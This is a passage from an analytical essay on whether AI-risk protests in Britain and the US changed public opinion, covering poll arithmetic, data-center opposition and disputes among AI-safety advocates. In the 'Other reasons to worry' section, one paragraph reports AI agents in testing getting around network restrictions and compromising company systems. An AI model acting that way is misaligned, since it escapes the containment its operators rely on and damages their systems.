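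PauseAI UK's organizers largely accept this order of events. They expect most public worry to come from advances in AI, and they see their own job as turning that worry into political pressure. On this view, a march hasn't failed just because the polls didn't change.

The polls also couldn't have detected the effect of marches this small unless millions of people heard about them. Suppose 1,000 people marched on November 21 and each won over 13 others, the number of extra Republican votes that researchers linked to each Tea Party protester. They would have persuaded 13,000 people, or about 0.02 percent of British adults. A typical poll's margin of error is around 3 percentage points, more than 100 times as large. To move a poll by 3 points, a march would have to change the answers of about 1.65 million adults. If it persuaded 5 percent of the people who heard about it, 33 million would have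 to hear about it.

Turkish, Indian and Italian outlets all reported on the London marches at the end of the year. But a short news item about hundreds of people wanting regulation probably persuades far fewer than 5 percent of its readers.

### Other reasons to worry

The largest protests came in the same months as a lot of alarming news, so even if polls had jumped after a march, the news might have caused the jump.

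Security incidents are probably the strongest rival explanation. Yeni Şafak reported that during internal testing in July 2026, AI agents got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the San Francisco march in September, OpenAI had disclosed six cases of worrying behavior by its models. The Engagious focus groups provide some direct evidence that incidents like these can worry people without any protest, though they were not a randomized experiment.

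The heads of AI companies also expressed more alarm in public. Anthropic's Dario Amodei endorsed a slowdown a few days before the September march, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed (Barmann 2026, *Tuesday Morning Topline*). Many more people must have heard about this than about a march of two dozen people. In Britain, the deputy prime minister said the government had to heed the warnings. The prime minister later called for urgent regulation after an AI-enabled cyberattack on the department that pays welfare benefits, according to ETV Bharat.

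Others had lost their jobs or feared they would. By July, technology companies had laid off more than 120,000 people that year, according to a count cited by Financial Express, although companies also cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. Huck reports that Microsoft offered buyouts to 60,000 employees and that the British bank Barclays announced 5,000 job cuts. The United States was also in a midterm election campaign, which can make people think about an issue even if they never see a protest.

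All of these could increase both turnout and worry, so protests and worry in polls could rise together even if no march had changed an onlooker's mind. To measure a march's effect, a pollster could ask the same people the same questions before and after it, and compare those who had heard about the march with those who had followed the same AI news but hadn't heard about it. Social Change Lab did something similar for Just Stop Oil's motorway blockade. Nobody seems to have published such a survey about an AI protest.

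### Why more people oppose data centers

American opposition to local data centers grew quickly in 2026. In Annenberg's spring survey, 49 percent of adults opposed building new data centers in their area. In the summer survey, which ended on July 19, 61 percent did. Support fell from 21 to 14 percent, so the share without a view either way must have fallen from about 30 to 25 percent. The rise in opposition was the largest change on any AI question between the two surveys.

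The 12-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. The summer survey had a margin of error of 3.5 points, and if the spring survey's was similar, the margin for a change between them is about 5 points (3.5 × √2). The 3-point fall in the share expecting AI to harm the country is well within that margin, and the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 2. Views of AI in general may have shifted slightly, but much less than views of data centers.

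Opposition to data centers also doesn't seem to reflect fear of AI. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of those who used it most. But similar shares of the two groups, 64 and 60 percent, opposed local data centers. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were opposed, and people under 30 were the most opposed of any age group, at 70 percent.

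Local campaigning is an obvious explanation for why views changed about data centers and not about AI, because protesters were rallying against data centers in dozens of states. A campaigner at a town meeting also has advantages over a stranger marching in San Francisco. Her listeners may know her, she is talking about a particular field and electricity bill, and the council she is addressing can reject the data center. European campaigners against GM crops had similar advantages.

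However, local campaigners can't have caused most of the rise just by talking to their neighbors. Suppose one in ten Americans lives near enough to a campaign to come across it. In the spring, 51 percent of people weren't opposed to data centers, so even if campaigners had persuaded all of those who lived nearby, national opposition would have risen by only about 5 points (0.1 × 51). To produce the whole 12-point rise this way, they would have had to reach almost a quarter of the country and persuade everyone there who wasn't already opposed.

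Campaigners may have had a larger effect through news coverage, since a fight over one county's water can worry people in another state. But there are several other explanations.

- Companies may have proposed data centers in more places. People who are indifferent to data centers in general may object to one at the end of their road, and the local campaign would then be a result of their opposition.
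- Electricity bills may have risen, or people may have started to blame data centers for bills that were already high.
- New York and Texas paused permits for large data centers. When two very different states both do this, residents may conclude that there is a real problem. But officials may also have been responding to voters who had already turned against data centers.
- Candidates in the midterms may have taken up the issue because it was popular in both parties.
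- The summer survey asked about AI's effects in six areas that the spring survey hadn't covered. If those questions came first, they could have put people in a more negative mood, although views of AI in general would probably have become more negative too.

Looking at where opposition rose would test these explanations. If it rose by 12 points even in places with no planned data center and no campaign, the cause is probably national news or prices. If it rose equally wherever companies had plans, whether or not anyone organized against them, the plans probably caused it. An extra rise in places with a campaign would suggest that campaigners made a difference, though they may have organized where people were already angriest. Annenberg hasn't published a breakdown like this.

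Campaigners probably did contribute, because the timing fits well and the change was specific. But their success wouldn't transfer easily to a march about extinction. A town meeting can't vote to stop an AI company from training its next system, and residents who block a data center can still use chatbots. Anews reports that campaigners against data centers came to the December march from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff, so Pull the Plug may be able to recruit from local disputes. In the American surveys, though, opposition to data centers rose by 12 points without people becoming any more negative about AI itself.

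### The argument among people who fear AI

Some of the strongest objections to AI protests come from people who agree with the protesters about the danger. On forums where AI safety researchers discuss their work, one critic called protest a symmetric weapon, meaning that it works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong, whereas a good argument should persuade more people if it is true. The critic also thought that protesters have to simplify their message to fit on a placard, that marching encourages an us-against-them mentality, and that a movement can't easily change its position if the evidence changes. On this view, people with a background in AI safety would do more good by spending the time on research.

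The point about symmetric weapons is right as far as evidence goes, which is why one hunger strike or one crowd should hardly change an observer's estimate of the danger. But campaigners also want people to think more about a worry most of them already have, and a march can achieve that without persuading anyone of anything false. The objection about wasted time applies to researchers, and most people on recent marches don't seem to have been researchers. The field also loses little if a few dozen researchers give up one afternoon a year.

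The risk of getting locked into a position is more serious. A group called PauseAI could hardly say that AI companies should speed up, even if it learned that this was safer. Its British organizers see the name as an advantage because it stops them from watering down their demand to please politicians.

Another person on the forum replied that people notice when nobody is angry. If they hear academic arguments that AI could kill everyone but see no one protesting, they may conclude that even the people making the arguments don't take them seriously. This argument also appeals to social proof, and it is plausible, but the reply relied on personal experience instead of data.

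An essay from early 2025, *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, makes a different case, which is that the protests came too soon. The argument goes like this:

1. People are easiest to persuade the first time they hear about a subject, and a failed attempt makes the next one harder.
2. Protests work by showing people who already share a concern that they aren't alone, so that each protest is larger than the last.
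3. Most of the public has no real view about extinction from AI, so there is little hidden concern for a protest to reveal.
4. A small protest now will therefore not grow, and many people's first impression of the subject will be "those crazy fringe protestors".

A PauseAI organizer replied that small protests are the only way to get big ones, and that there was no evidence for the claim about backfire. Others gave counterexamples of protests that started large without months of small ones, such as the George Floyd protests and a German campaign against a new railway station. The organizer's defenders answered that such protests draw on years of earlier activism, and that southern Germany had a long history of environmental protest. One skeptic predicted that a movement that hasn't grown for many months is unlikely to start growing.

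That prediction has done badly so far. The organizer said at the time that San Francisco's protests had stayed at about 25 to 40 people. A little over a year later, nearly 200 people marched there, and then about 400, though the September march was back to the old size. A different group led the larger marches, and AI had become much more capable by then, so the growth doesn't show that the small protests were necessary.

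The third step of the essay's argument has also weakened. By September 2026 most Americans were telling pollsters they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. If that concern is real, protesters now have something to reveal. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory agreed that activism won't achieve much until people are informed, but argued that groups like PauseAI help to inform them.

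Nobody knows whether early protests gave many people a bad first impression. The passers-by who stopped to talk in New York were friendly, but people who think a protester is crazy usually don't stop. The protests were so small that few people can have heard about the idea of extinction from AI through them, and by now far more have heard it from the heads of AI companies.

### "Manufactured" panic

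Hostile writers treated the September protests as staged. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) put "protests" in quotation marks and mocked the San Francisco marchers' apocalyptic predictions. Three days earlier, Welborn (2026) had published *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* on HotAir, another conservative site. Welborn later repeated Eastman's headline.

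The T-shirts and robots show that somebody planned the march, as is true of almost every march. It matters more to an onlooker whether the marchers believe what they say and how they came to believe it. Two dozen people marched, and someone with a lot of money who wanted to fake a popular movement could presumably have found more.

Writers on the left instead accused AI companies of spreading fear to sell their products. Wonkette's *AI Is Going To Kill Us All* (2026) ridicules a 27-year-old who quit Anthropic after four months and issued a warning, and argues that executives talk about dangerous AI because it raises their share prices. A warning from someone who worked there for four months deserves less weight than one from someone who had run safety tests for years, and executives may have mixed motives for saying that their products are powerful.

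The accusation fits the protesters much less well, because they want companies to stop building the product, and the September marchers asked employees to quit. Miller told Foot that it was "totally understandable" for people to suspect a marketing stunt, and that he wished the danger were a hoax. Three years earlier, he had stood outside Google DeepMind with one other person, when there was no publicity to gain.

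The protesters' argument now depends partly on warnings from company heads and former employees, so anyone who distrusts these people has a reason to distrust the protesters too. A march of two dozen people may also reach most of its audience through writers who dislike it. A Legal Insurrection reader in Ohio, for example, would not have seen the marchers in San Francisco and may have heard them described only as part of a manufactured panic.
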